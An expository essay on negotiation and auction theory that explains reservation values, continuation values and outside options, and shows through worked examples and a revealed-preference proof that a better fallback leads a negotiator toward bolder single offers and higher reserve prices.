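# Reservation values, outside options and the choice of a first offer in negotiation

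## Fallbacks, reservation values and the setting of the problem

A party to a negotiation usually has something to fall back on if the talks fail. A worker who turns down a job offer keeps their current job, and a plaintiff who refuses a settlement goes to trial. Negotiation theorists call the worth of this fallback the party's reservation value. It is best known as a floor, since nobody should sign a deal worth less than their fallback. It is less obvious how the fallback should affect what a negotiator proposes.

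Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, describes a seller, Aruna, who values her house at £50,000, and a buyer, Mohan, who would pay up to £70,000. A second buyer has made her a fixed offer. Suppose, for simplicity, that this offer is £55,000, that Mohan doesn't know about it, and that Aruna can name him a single price, which he takes or leaves. Without the second buyer's offer, she would have asked £62,000. The offer raises the lowest price she should accept from Mohan from £50,000 to £55,000. It may also give her reason to ask him for more than £62,000, because any price near the top of what he might pay carries some chance of refusal, and she now loses less if Mohan refuses. But £62,000 was already above the offer, and Mohan is exactly as likely to pay it as before, which is a reason to keep the price the same.

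### Utility, acceptance and expected utility

To answer the question, we need a common scale for prices, refusals and chances. *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, 2024), a short paper on how software agents should bid, gives every possible agreement a utility between 0 and 1 that measures how much the agent values it. The end points are a convention. Nash (1950) points out in *The Bargaining Problem*, the paper that founded the modern theory of bargaining, that multiplying all of a person's utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, does not change the preferences they represent.

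An agent's preferences determine the relative spacing of the numbers, because utilities have to rank gambles as well as sure things. In Nash's example, a man will get either a Buick or a Cadillac on the toss of a coin, and the toss has a utility halfway between those of the two cars. So if the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst 0, the agent is indifferent between an outcome of utility 0.5 and a coin toss between the best and the worst. The utilities therefore already reflect any dislike of gambling. If Aruna is indifferent to risk over sums of this size, and £50,000 has utility 0 and £70,000 has utility 1, then her £62,000 has utility 0.6 and the firm bid has utility 0.25.

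An offer is a proposal of one particular agreement. Its acceptance probability, written *a*, is the proposer's estimate of the chance that the other side will agree to it. Florijn and colleagues model an agent that must estimate this chance because it knows its own utilities but not its opponent's. They call one offer riskier than another when it has a higher utility for the proposer and a lower acceptance probability.

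In their running example, Bo wants to have dinner with a friend, Ace, and has time to propose only one restaurant. The Italian is worth 0.5 to Bo, and Ace would agree to it with probability 0.4. Sushi is worth 0.9, and Ace would agree with probability 0.2. Fast food is worth 0.3, and Ace would agree with probability 0.9. If a refusal leaves Bo with nothing, the expected utility of each proposal is its utility times its acceptance probability: 0.20 for the Italian, 0.18 for sushi and 0.27 for fast food. Bo should therefore propose fast food, even though Bo likes it least.

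When failure is worth something, a second term comes in. Write *u* for the utility of the offer and *r* for the reservation value, the utility the agent receives if the negotiation ends without agreement. Then

expected utility of a single offer = *a* · *u* + (1 − *a*) · *r*.

The first term covers acceptance and the second covers refusal. A rise in *r* means that failure to reach a deal has become more valuable while the value of every deal is unchanged. Stretching or shifting the whole scale could also increase *r*, but without changing any decision.

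### The alternating offers protocol

A protocol is the set of rules for who may do what, and when. In the standard one, the alternating offers protocol, one party makes an offer and the other either accepts, which ends the negotiation on those terms, or refuses and makes a counteroffer, and so on in turn. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, credit the first study of this procedure to Ingolf Ståhl, who from 1967 analysed versions with a finite number of rounds by reasoning backwards from the last one. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 version, now the textbook case, earlier offers do not bind the parties, and there is no last round, so they can in principle disagree for ever.

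Designers of negotiating software mostly put a deadline back in. *An Autonomous Negotiating Agent Framework with Reinforcement Learning Based Strategies* (2021) uses a common variant, the stacked alternating offers protocol, in which a party can use its turn to make an offer, accept the current one or walk away. The deadline may be a number of rounds or an amount of clock time. In Florijn and colleagues' model it is a maximum number of rounds, after which the agent receives *r*. They add that an agent that can make offers without penalty has no reason to walk away early, because one more offer might succeed and leaves the agent no worse off if it fails. Aruna's single price is the shortest negotiation with a deadline.

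### Two meanings of "reservation value"

The literature uses "reservation value" in two ways. In *An Autonomous Negotiating Agent Framework*, as in Florijn and colleagues' model, it is the utility a negotiator receives if there is no agreement. In *Increasing negotiation performance at the edge of the network* (2020), it is the minimum utility an offer must have to be acceptable. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020), a literature review, combines the two by defining it as the least favourable proposal that is still better than ending without a deal.

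In the last round, the payoff on failure and the value of the lowest acceptable deal are both *r*. Refusing the final offer gives the agent *r* for certain, so the agent should accept anything worth more than *r* and refuse anything worth less.

One round earlier, an agent's payoff on failure and the lowest deal it should accept can differ, because the negotiation continues after a refusal. The agent's expected payoff from the remaining rounds is called the continuation value. In the dinner example, suppose Ace speaks first and suggests a fourth place, a salad bar worth 0.25 to Bo, and Bo can still make one proposal afterwards, with the same chances as before. Failure is worth 0 to Bo, so if this were the last offer, Bo should accept it. But Bo's own proposal of fast food has an expected utility of 0.27. The lowest deal Bo should accept is now worth 0.27, so Bo should refuse the salad bar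 even though it is much better than no dinner.

The gap can be much wider when the opponent's behaviour is predictable. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011) describes two players, *a* and *b*, who divide a pie that shrinks with every round of delay to a fraction δ of its former size. Both get nothing if they fail to agree. With a single round, *a* proposes to keep the whole pie and *b*, who can do no better, accepts. With two rounds, *b* proposes in the last and can expect to take everything that remains by then, which is δ. So in the first round *a* has to offer *b* a share of δ and keep only 1 − δ. If the pie loses a tenth of its size per round, *b* turns down anything under 90 per cent in the first round but would accept a share of zero in a final round in which *a* proposed, even though failing to agree would leave *b* with nothing in both cases.

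If a party can walk away at any time and collect its fallback undiminished, its continuation value is never less than *r*. It is strictly more whenever some offer better than *r* might still be accepted and making that offer carries no penalty. Waiting has value in this sense, and negotiation scholars outside computer science make the same point. Lax (1985), in *Optimal Search in Negotiation Analysis*, argues that a seller's bottom line with one buyer should come from the value of searching for others, minus the time and money spent searching. It is clearest to use "reservation value" for the payoff if negotiation fails, and "continuation value" for the lowest acceptable utility before the last round, since the continuation value determines it.

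### Neighbouring terms

Aruna thinks in pounds rather than utilities, and a floor expressed in money is called a reservation price. Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, put such limits at the centre of his 1982 book *The Art and Science of Negotiation*. A reservation price can differ from the price of the fallback. The legal scholar Russell Korobkin, in an extract that Folberg, Golann and colleagues (2010) reprint in *Preparation, BATNAs & Power, Goal-Setting*, imagines a man who wants to buy a catering business and could buy another for $190,000. If the two are identical, he should pay at most $190,000 for the first. If he values the first at $10,000 more than the second, his limit is $200,000, and if he values it at $10,000 less, his limit is $180,000. Korobkin also describes a plaintiff with a 75 per cent chance of winning $100,000 at trial, who expects $75,000 on average but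 might still reasonably settle for $50,000 to avoid the fees, strain and risk. On a utility scale, *r* already includes these adjustments. Setting Aruna's floor at £55,000 assumes that she does not care which of the two buyers gets the house.

A fallback is popularly called a BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. The term comes from *Getting to Yes*, the negotiation manual that Roger Fisher and William Ury published in 1981 and later revised with Bruce Patton. The manual calls the BATNA "the standard against which any proposed agreement should be measured". A BATNA is a course of action, and the reservation value is what that course of action is worth. Sebenius (2016), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, objects to the manual's description of a BATNA as the results one can get "without negotiating". A BATNA is very often a deal with somebody else, as Aruna's is. It can even be further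 bargaining with the same party, so Sebenius sets the least acceptable deal at the expected value of whatever would follow a "no". This broad reading includes the continuation value in the BATNA. It is sound advice for a negotiator, but it blurs the distinction between the fallback and the continuation value, which a model with several rounds depends on.

Economists also distinguish outside options from disagreement points. An outside option is a payoff a party can take by leaving the negotiation for good, and Muthoo classes the second buyer's bid as one. A disagreement point is the pair of payoffs, one for each party, from which each party's gains are measured in a bargaining solution. The concept goes back to Nash's 1950 paper, where he singles out "no cooperation" and sets both parties' utilities for it at zero. Its other common name, threat point, reflects Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative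 Games* (1953), which extends the theory to situations where threats play a role. A better disagreement point shifts the predicted agreement, whereas an outside option matters only when it is worth more to a party than the deal.

Both differ from an inside option, which is what a party receives while the disagreement lasts. Aruna's inside option is the use of the house until she sells it, and a union's is strike pay. A breakdown ends the talks irrevocably, without either side having chosen to end them at that moment. In Muthoo's example, two firms are haggling over the returns from a new technology when a third firm discovers a better one.

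### Where the acceptance probabilities come from

In the formula for expected utility, *u* and *r* describe the proposer's own situation, and *a* describes someone else's behaviour. Models of negotiation differ in how they obtain *a*.

A decision model takes *a* as given. Florijn and colleagues give their agent a list of acceptance probabilities, fixed for the whole negotiation, and look for the offers that maximise its expected utility. The calculation is the same whether the opponent is shrewd or stubborn, as long as the probabilities are right. According to *Negotiation Strategies under Sigmoid Preferences*, Raiffa called a similar approach "prescriptive-descriptive", with advice for one party based on a description of how people actually behave. Sebenius, in his 1992 survey *Negotiation Analysis*, likewise holds that advice to one side need not assume that the other is fully rational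 in the game-theoretic sense.

A game model derives *a* by giving the opponent utilities and choices too, and assuming that the opponent accepts any offer worth at least as much as refusing. In the equilibrium that Binmore and colleagues describe, each player offers the other exactly what the other would get by refusing, and the other accepts at once. The aim is to predict the agreement that rational bargainers will reach and to explain how it depends on factors such as their patience. Binmore and colleagues say that such a theory is of no more than background interest to people who write bargaining manuals.

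The two kinds of model give very different results for Aruna's case. Suppose she knows that Mohan will pay anything up to £70,000, and he knows that she will name only one price. Then she asks £70,000, or a pound less to be safe, and he pays. The firm bid doesn't affect her choice of price, because it could do so only if she had to weigh a higher price against a lower chance of getting it, and here the probability that Mohan accepts a given price is either one or zero. Her problem exists because she is unsure what Mohan will pay. Game theorists can include that uncertainty too, but they then have to specify what each party believes about the other.

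The decision model avoids this work by assuming that the probabilities of Mohan's answers do not change when the seller's fallback improves. Florijn and colleagues ensure this by making the reservation value private information, which is reasonable if Mohan cannot find out about the other buyer. If he hears of the other bid, or infers it from a high asking price, he may answer differently, and a game model is needed to work out how.

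## How a fallback changes the best single offer

If the opponent's answers do not depend on the proposer's fallback, a little algebra shows how a better fallback affects a single offer. The expected utility *a* · *u* + (1 − *a*) · *r* can also be written as

expected utility = *r* + *a* · (*u* − *r*).

The agent starts from *r*, and with probability *a* the offer is accepted and the agent gains *u* − *r*, the amount by which the offer beats the fallback. *Optimal Non-adaptive Concession Strategies with Incomplete Information*, by Baarslag, Hadfi and colleagues, uses this form to work out how negotiating software should make concessions. Since *r* is the same for every offer, the best offer is the one with the largest *a* · (*u* − *r*).

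When *r* rises, every offer's margin shrinks by the same amount, so offers with small margins lose a larger fraction of theirs. Safe offers tend to have small margins, because the proposer has usually given something up to make acceptance likely. A better fallback therefore makes safe offers less attractive relative to riskier ones.

### The dinner example with a fallback

Florijn and colleagues rework Bo's choice of restaurant with a reservation value of 0.2 in place of 0.

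| Proposal | Utility to Bo | Chance Ace accepts | Expected utility if *r* = 0 | Expected utility if *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast food | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Italian | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Sushi | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.34 |

The ranking reverses completely. Bo should now propose sushi, which leaves one chance in five of a dinner with Ace, where fast food gave nine chances in ten. (The paper's own table prints fast food's chance of refusal as 1 − 0.1 where it should be 1 − 0.9, but its total of 0.29 is right.)

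Fast food is worth 0.3 to Bo, which is still more than the fallback, so Bo should accept it if Ace suggests it as a last offer. But its margin has fallen by two thirds, from 0.3 to 0.1, while sushi's has fallen by less than a quarter, from 0.9 to 0.7. A fallback can therefore change what an agent should propose even when it doesn't rule out any deal.

Bo's expected utility rises from 0.27 to 0.34. Bo would have gained 0.02 of that by still proposing fast food and using the fallback one time in ten. The other 0.05 comes from switching to sushi. Bo's tastes haven't changed, but the new choice looks like one a less cautious person would make. *Outside options and risk attitude* (2025) discusses this resemblance in general terms.

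### The switching point

To find where the switch happens, treat *r* as a variable. The expected utility of each proposal is then a straight line:

- fast food: 0.27 + 0.1*r*
- Italian: 0.20 + 0.6*r*
- sushi: 0.18 + 0.8*r*

Each line starts at *a* · *u*, the value of the proposal when the fallback is worth nothing. Its slope is 1 − *a*, the chance of refusal, because Bo gets the fallback only if Ace refuses. Bolder proposals have steeper lines, and Bo's best proposal at any *r* is the one with the highest line at that *r*.

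Now take any safer offer *s* and any bolder offer *b*. Setting their expected utilities equal and solving for *r* gives the switching point:

*r*\* = [*a*(s) · *u*(s) − *a*(b) · *u*(b)] / [*a*(s) − *a*(b)].

The safer offer is better when the fallback is worth less than *r*\*, and the bolder offer is better when it is worth more. For fast food and sushi, *r*\* is (0.27 − 0.18) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.09 / 0.7, or about 0.129. If the numerator is negative, the bolder offer is better even when the fallback is worth nothing.

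The switch to the bolder offer always comes while the safer offer is still worth more than the fallback, provided the bolder offer has some chance of success. If *r* equalled the utility of the safer offer, proposing that offer would gain nothing over the fallback, but proposing the bolder one would still have an expected gain. The bolder offer must therefore become the better choice at a lower *r*. Bo should stop proposing fast food when *r* reaches 0.129 but, in a last round, should still accept it until *r* reaches 0.3.

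The Italian restaurant is never Bo's best proposal, because it beats fast food only if *r* is above 0.14 and sushi only if *r* is below 0.10. If Bo instead drew lots, proposing fast food with probability two sevenths and sushi with probability five sevenths, Ace would accept 40 per cent of the time, as with the Italian restaurant, but the average of *a* · *u* would be 0.206 instead of 0.20. Since the chance of refusal is the same, the lottery is better than the Italian restaurant at every *r*, and either fast food or sushi must be at least as good as the lottery.

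If the Italian were worth slightly more to Bo, at 0.55, it would be the best proposal for any *r* between 0.10 and 0.20. As *r* rose, Bo's best proposal would move from fast food to the Italian and then to sushi. So whether an agent becomes gradually bolder or jumps from a cautious offer to an extreme one depends on which compromises are available.

### Why a better fallback never favours a safer offer

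The same result holds for any set of offers. If *r* rises and the acceptance probabilities stay fixed, the best offer can't change to one that the opponent is more likely to accept. Suppose that offer X is best when the reservation value is *r*₁, and that offer Y is best when it has the higher value *r*₂. Then X does at least as well as Y at *r*₁, and Y does at least as well as X at *r*₂:

*a*(X) · [*u*(X) − *r*₁] ≥ *a*(Y) · [*u*(Y) − *r*₁]

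*a*(Y) · [*u*(Y) − *r*₂] ≥ *a*(X) · [*u*(X) − *r*₂]

Add the two inequalities. The products *a*(X) · *u*(X) and *a*(Y) · *u*(Y) appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

[*a*(X) − *a*(Y)] · (*r*₂ − *r*₁) ≥ 0.

Since *r*₂ is larger than *r*₁, *a*(X) must be at least as large as *a*(Y). Y must also be worth at least as much to the proposer as X, as long as some offer still has a chance of beating the fallback. Y is no more likely than X to be accepted, so it can match X at *r*₂ only if its margin is at least as large.

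The proof holds for any number of offers, any spacing between them and any rate at which acceptance falls as they get bolder. Economists call it a revealed preference argument because it compares a person's choices in two situations. Baldenius and Reichelstein (2000), in *Comparative statics of monopoly pricing*, use it to show that a monopolist must sell more when the cost of each unit falls. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, uses the same two steps to show that if bidders have no reason to lie about what an object is worth to them, a bidder who values it more must have at least as good a chance of winning it. A proposer with a better fallback is like a bidder who values the object less, because they gain less from a deal.

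There is also a general theory of such results. *Monotone Comparative Statics* (Shannon and Milgrom, 1994) derives a necessary and sufficient condition for the best choices in a problem to move in one direction as a parameter changes. *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"* (Amir and Rietzke, 2025) shows that considerably weaker conditions are enough when comparing only two situations, such as one negotiator before and after a second bid arrives. The choice of a single offer is an easy case for either approach, because an extra unit of *r* adds 1 − *a* to an offer's expected utility, which is always larger for a bolder offer.

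This result assumes that the acceptance probabilities do not change with the fallback. Suppose the second buyer's bid also convinces Aruna that houses like hers are in greater demand than she had thought. Her estimate of what Mohan will pay then rises along with her fallback, and her new best price may well have a higher estimated chance of acceptance than the old one had before the bid. The result can also fail when the opponent reacts to the proposer's fallback, though it does not always do so. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses a game in which a buyer and a seller submit sealed offers. In equilibrium, each side's offer still moves in one direction as its own reservation price rises.

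### When the best offer stays the same

A better fallback does not always change the best offer. If *r* rises from 0 to 0.1, Bo should still propose fast food, because no option between fast food and sushi is good enough to make Bo switch sooner. Once *r* passes 0.129, sushi is the best proposal, and it remains so until *r* reaches 0.9 because there is no bolder suggestion for Ace to consider. At 0.9, no restaurant is worth proposing.

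If the opponent is sure to accept an offer, the fallback must be worth more before another offer becomes better. The value of the sure offer doesn't change with *r*, because the agent never uses the fallback. If Ace were certain to agree to fast food, that proposal would be worth 0.3 to Bo whatever *r* was, and sushi would become the better offer once *r* passed 0.15 instead of 0.129.

The same is true of prices when the buyer's limit has a known minimum. Bulow and Roberts (1989), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions*, observe that a seller who knows that every customer values a good at some minimum amount or more will never charge less than that amount, even if she decides to sell to everyone. Suppose a buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $250,000 and $300,000. A seller with a fallback of $200,000 can ask $250,000 and gain $50,000 for certain. If she asks $260,000,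 she gains $60,000 with probability 80 per cent, or $48,000 on average. The certain sale is therefore better, and its advantage is larger for any seller with a lower fallback, so raising the fallback from $150,000 to $200,000 leaves the best price at $250,000. With a fallback of $240,000, however, the certain sale gains her only $10,000, while asking $270,000 gains her $30,000 with probability 60 per cent, or $18,000 on average.

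### Offers on a continuous scale

When the proposer can fine-tune the offer, even a small improvement in the fallback usually changes it. Baarslag and colleagues consider two parties who divide a pie of size 1. The proposer asks for a share *x*, which is also its utility. The opponent accepts any share above its own reservation value, and the proposer thinks that this value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A demand for *x* leaves the opponent 1 − *x*, so the chance of acceptance is *a* = 1 − *x*, and the expected utility of the demand is

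(1 − *x*) · *x* + *x* · *r* = *x* · (1 + *r* − *x*).

The two factors on the right add up to 1 + *r*. A product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal, so the best demand is *x* = (1 + *r*)/2. The opponent accepts this demand with probability (1 − *r*)/2, and the expected utility of making it is (1 + *r*)²/4.

| Reservation value | Best demand | Chance of acceptance | Expected utility | Expected gain over the fallback |
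|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

When *r* rises, the demand rises by half as much. The expected gain from negotiating shrinks quickly, because less room is left between the fallback and the whole pie. An agent with a reservation value of 0.8 should ask for nine tenths of the pie, but it can expect to gain almost nothing by negotiating.

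Baarslag and colleagues also give an example in dollars. A seller will accept as little as $250,000 for a house and can name one price. As far as the seller knows, the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $200,000 to $300,000. The best price is $275,000, halfway between the seller's fallback and the buyer's highest possible limit, and the buyer has a 25 per cent chance of accepting it. If the seller's fallback improves to $260,000, the best price rises to $280,000 and the chance of a sale drops to 20 per cent.

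Changing the price adds little to what the seller expects to get. With the $250,000 fallback, the seller expects $256,250. The better fallback would raise that to $263,750 even if the seller kept asking $275,000, and moving to $280,000 would raise it only another $250, to $264,000. A price close to the best one earns almost as much, so a seller who keeps the old price after a modest improvement in the fallback loses almost nothing. However, the loss grows with the square of the improvement, and even a small improvement can lead to a large loss when the choice is between a few widely spaced offers, as it is for Bo.

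Baarslag and colleagues list the expected utility of the $275,000 offer as 0.25, on a scale where $250,000 is 0 and $300,000 is 1. That figure is right if the buyer's limit lies between $250,000 and $300,000. With the wider range, acceptance is half as likely, so the expected utility is 0.125. The best price is $275,000 in both cases, because adding buyers who would refuse every price under consideration reduces the chance of selling at each of those prices by the same proportion.

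### The rule for a seller's price

A uniform range of limits is convenient, but the same reasoning works for other beliefs. It also shows whether Aruna should raise her price when she has a firm bid of £55,000. Suppose she had chosen £62,000 because she thought Mohan's limit was equally likely to be anywhere from £50,000 to £74,000. Before the bid, keeping the house was worth £50,000 to her. Asking £1 more would have given her a one-half chance of earning that extra pound, an expected gain of 50p. It would also have carried a 1 in 24,000 chance of losing the sale and its £12,000 margin, an expected cost of 50p. Her best price was £62,000 because the expected gain and cost were equal there.

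After the bid arrives, the expected gain from asking another pound is still 50p. But losing the sale now costs Aruna only £7,000, so the expected cost falls to 29p. She should raise the price until gain and cost are equal again, at £64,500. Her floor has gone up by £5,000 and her asking price by £2,500, while the chance that Mohan accepts has dropped from 50 per cent to about 40. Mohan's limit is £70,000, so he would buy at either price. If his limit were £63,000, the higher price would lose her the sale and leave her with the £55,000 bid.

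In general, write *F*(*p*) for the probability that the buyer's limit is below the price *p*, and *f*(*p*) for the probability density at *p*, which is roughly the chance that the limit falls within one pound of *p*. Now *r* stands for the fallback in money. Asking one more pound gains 1 − *F*(*p*) on average and costs (*p* − *r*) · *f*(*p*). Setting the two equal gives the rule

*p* − (1 − *F*(*p*)) / *f*(*p*) = *r*.

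For a uniform range with top end *H*, the fraction equals *H* − *p*, so the rule becomes *p* = (*H* + *r*)/2. This gives Aruna's £64,500 and the other seller's $275,000 and $280,000.

Bulow and Roberts explain the left-hand side of the rule in terms of ordinary monopoly pricing. The probability of a sale corresponds to the quantity sold, and the left-hand side is marginal revenue, the extra revenue from a small increase in that quantity. The fallback is the cost of the good, since a seller who makes a deal gives the fallback up. A monopolist expands sales until marginal revenue falls to marginal cost, so if the cost goes up, she sells a lower quantity at a higher price. Bulow and Roberts note that a seller who values the good more should likewise set a higher minimum price and will sell less often.

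Bo's switching point is also a marginal revenue. Going from sushi to fast food raises *a* · *u* by 0.09 and the chance of a deal by 0.7, a gain of 0.129 per unit of acceptance probability. Bo gives up the fallback whenever there is a deal, so fast food is the better proposal only if the fallback is worth less than 0.129.

The comparison also explains why the best price sometimes jumps. If marginal revenue does not fall steadily as the quantity grows, the equation for *p* can have several solutions, and a small rise in *r* can move the best price from one solution to a much higher one. Bo skips the Italian for the same reason, on a smaller scale. Going from sushi to the Italian adds 0.10 per unit of acceptance, and going on to fast food adds 0.14, so anyone who finds the first step worthwhile should take the second as well. Myerson's general solution averages marginal revenue over the ranges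 where it does not fall steadily.

### Reserve prices in auctions

Myerson arrived at the rule by asking which of all possible selling procedures gives the highest expected return to a seller who does not know what the buyers will pay, assuming that everyone is indifferent to risk. When there is only one buyer, the best procedure is to name a single price and keep the object if the buyer refuses. A take-it-or-leave-it offer therefore does more than simplify the mathematics, because a seller who can credibly stick to it can't expect to do better with any more elaborate scheme.

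In Myerson's example, the object is worthless to the seller, and the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The best price is 50, with an expected revenue of 25, although the seller turns away half of the buyers who would have paid something. If the object were worth 20 to the seller, the best price would be 60 and the expected return 36. These are 100 times the figures for *r* = 0.2 in the division of the pie.

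With several bidders, the price given by the rule becomes a reserve price, the lowest bid the seller will accept. Riley and Samuelson (1981), in *Optimal Auctions*, derived the result independently. They stress that the best reserve is always higher than the seller's own value for the object and does not depend on the number of bidders. The number does not matter because raising the reserve by one pound changes the outcome in only two cases. The seller gains the pound if exactly one bidder is willing to pay the reserve, and loses the sale if the highest bidder's limit is right at the reserve. Both cases require all the other bidders to be below the reserve, so the number of bidders changes their probabilities in the same proportion, and the balance between gain and loss is the same as for a single buyer.

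How much of an improvement in the fallback a seller should pass on to the price depends on the seller's beliefs about buyers' limits. With a uniform range of limits, the proportion is half. Baldenius and Reichelstein show this for a monopolist with a straight-line demand curve, which is equivalent to a uniform range. Foster and Ødegaard (2026), in *Setting Optimal Reserve Prices Using Fine-Tuned Language Models*, estimated the upper part of the distribution of buyers' limits for individual cars, using the listings and bids from about 65,800 online auctions held between 2014 and 2023. They found that, for most cars, each extra dollar the car is worth to its seller raises the best reserve by between $1.06 and $1.29. The increase is larger than in the uniform case because some of the people willing to pay a high price for one of these cars would pay much more, so the chance of a sale falls slowly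 as the price rises. With a uniform range, a seller who raises the price soon reaches the top of the range.

The data do not show what each car was worth to its seller, so Foster and Ødegaard calculated the best reserve prices for a range of assumed values, each a fraction of the second-highest bid that their model predicted for the car.

| Seller's value as a share of the predicted second-highest bid | Median best reserve | Share of winning bids that reach the reserve |
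|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3,808 | 99.9% |
| 0.2 | $11,054 | 96.2% |
| 0.467 | $20,686 | 72.3% |
| 0.8 | $32,694 | 37.2% |
| 1 | $39,920 | 24.0% |

They chose 0.467 as their main assumption because it reproduces the share of auctions with a reserve in which bidding reached the reserve. The table shows what the rule recommends and is not evidence that sellers follow it. The recommended reserve for a typical car can differ tenfold depending on a number that only the seller knows.

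Foster and Ødegaard also applied the single-offer formula to the 4,194 auctions in which the car sold for less than the reserve their model recommended. They estimated what would have happened if each seller had turned down the final bid and made the highest bidder one last offer at the recommended reserve, keeping the car if the bidder refused. The seller would have given up a certain sale for a chance at a more profitable one, and the median chance of acceptance was 48.1 per cent. Sellers would still have gained on average, with a median expected gain of $1,239 per car and a total of $11.9 million, or 11.8 per cent of what the cars had sold for. The total ranges from $6.1 million to $15.8 million if the assumed share is 0.40 or 0.50 instead of 0.467.

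The calculation assumes that the bidder treats the last offer as final, and the auction site does not record how such negotiations end. If a seller could get no more from these negotiations than the value of keeping the car, the best reserve with two or more bidders would be exactly that value. Foster and Ødegaard show that the best reserve rises from that value to the full figure as the seller's share of the gains from negotiation increases.

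## Whether the agent is taking more risk

Florijn and colleagues write that an agent with a good fallback can adopt a "risk-seeking strategy". The everyday sense of the term fits the dinner example, where having a meal in the freezer, a fallback worth 0.2, leads Bo to propose sushi instead of fast food, even though Ace will probably refuse. In economics, however, "risk-seeking" describes an attitude. A risk-seeking person prefers a monetary gamble to receiving its average value for certain.

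Bo's attitude to risk stays the same. The freezer meal does not change the utilities of the restaurants, which already reflect how Bo feels about gambling, or Bo's rule of maximising expected utility. If Ace offered to settle on a fourth restaurant worth 0.35 to Bo, Bo should accept, because the chance of sushi is worth 0.34.

The only change is that Bo now loses less if Ace refuses, so Bo can tolerate a larger chance of refusal. The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen built a theory of bargaining on the largest chance of refusal each party can tolerate.

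### Three senses of risk

"Risk" can mean the chance of ending without a deal, the spread of the possible outcomes, or how bad the worst outcome is. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation. For a single offer it is

standard deviation = √(*a* · (1 − *a*)) · (*u* − *r*).

| Proposal | Reservation value | Chance of no deal | Standard deviation | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast food | 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 |
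| Fast food | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Sushi | 0 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Sushi | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.2 |

The fallback makes each proposal safer because it improves the worst outcome and brings the possible outcomes closer together, without changing the chance of refusal. But Bo moves from the first row of the table to the last. The chance of no deal rises from 0.1 to 0.8 and the standard deviation from 0.09 to 0.28, even though the worst case is better.

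The standard deviation also equals the offer's expected gain over the fallback, *a* · (*u* − *r*), multiplied by the square root of the odds of refusal, (1 − *a*)/*a*. If a bolder offer is the better choice, its expected gain is at least as large as the safer offer's and its odds of refusal are higher. Switching from the safer offer to the bolder one therefore always raises the standard deviation if the fallback stays the same.

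The spread of outcomes can still end up narrower than it was before the fallback improved. Suppose two parties are dividing a pie and the opponent accepts a demand for *x* with probability 1 − *x*. A risk-neutral agent should then raise its demand from 0.5 to 0.6 when *r* rises from 0 to 0.2. The better fallback alone would cut the standard deviation of the agent's payoff from 0.25 to 0.15, and the higher demand raises it only to 0.20. When *r* is 0.5 and the agent adjusts its demand again, the standard deviation is 0.11. As its fallback improves, this agent fails to reach a deal more often, but its payoff varies less and its worst outcome is better.

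### An agent who dislikes gambling

To separate attitude from circumstances, measure offers in money, or in shares of the pie, and write *v*(*x*) for the utility of receiving *x*. The fallback pays *r* in the same units. The expected utility of asking for *x* is then

*v*(*r*) + *a*(*x*) · [*v*(*x*) − *v*(*r*)].

This is the earlier formula with *v*(*x*) in place of *u* and *v*(*r*) in place of *r*. The earlier proof needs only that a better fallback has a higher utility, so it holds for every *v* that increases with money. A better fallback therefore never gives agents a reason to make a safer offer, whether they like or dislike risk, as long as their attitude to risk and the acceptance probabilities stay fixed.

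The size of the response does depend on attitude. A risk-neutral agent has a straight line for *v*. A risk-averse agent has a curve that flattens as *x* grows, because each extra slice of pie adds less utility than the one before. Take *v*(*x*) = √*x*. With no fallback, the agent maximises (1 − *x*) · √*x*, and the best demand is 1/3. With a fallback of 0.2, it maximises (1 − *x*) · (√*x* − √0.2). Setting the slope to zero gives

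1 − 3*x* + 2√(0.2*x*) = 0,

and the solution is *x* = 5/9.

| Fallback | Best demand, risk-neutral agent | Best demand, square-root agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| 0.2 | 0.600 | 0.556 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.738 |
| 0.8 | 0.900 | 0.899 |

The cautious agent asks for less in every row. Pease and Whitmeyer (2026), in *On Risk Aversion in Auctions*, explain why in a closely related setting, an auction where the winner pays their bid. They call one bid safer than another if anyone who prefers it would still prefer it after becoming more risk-averse, whatever they believe about the other bidders. When a bidder knows what winning and losing are worth, the higher bid is safer. It wins more often but gains less from winning, so its payoffs lie between the best and worst payoffs of the lower bid. Likewise, a negotiator who demands less reaches a deal more often but gains less from it. Caution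 therefore lowers the demand, while a better fallback raises it.

The fallback also moves the cautious agent's first offer further than the risk-neutral agent's, by 0.22 compared with 0.10 when *r* goes from 0 to 0.2. This is because the cautious agent's utility is a square root, which rises most steeply near zero, so the first fifth of the pie provides 45 per cent of the utility of the whole. Without a fallback, a refusal leaves the agent with nothing, where the curve is steepest. A fallback of 0.2 puts it past the steepest part, and from there to the whole pie the curve is much closer to a straight line.

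A ratio called the fear of ruin makes the comparison exact. Robert Aumann and Mordecai Kurz introduced it in 1977, and Foncel and Treich (2005), in *Fear of Ruin*, show that it governs choices between two-outcome gambles that share the same worst outcome. A single offer is such a gamble, with the fallback as the worst outcome. The ratio is

[*v*(*x*) − *v*(*r*)] / *v*′(*x*),

where *v*′(*x*) is the slope of the curve at *x*. It measures how much an agent that expects to receive *x* would pay, per unit of probability, to remove a small chance of getting only *r*. In the pie example, the best demand is the one at which this ratio equals 1 − *x*.

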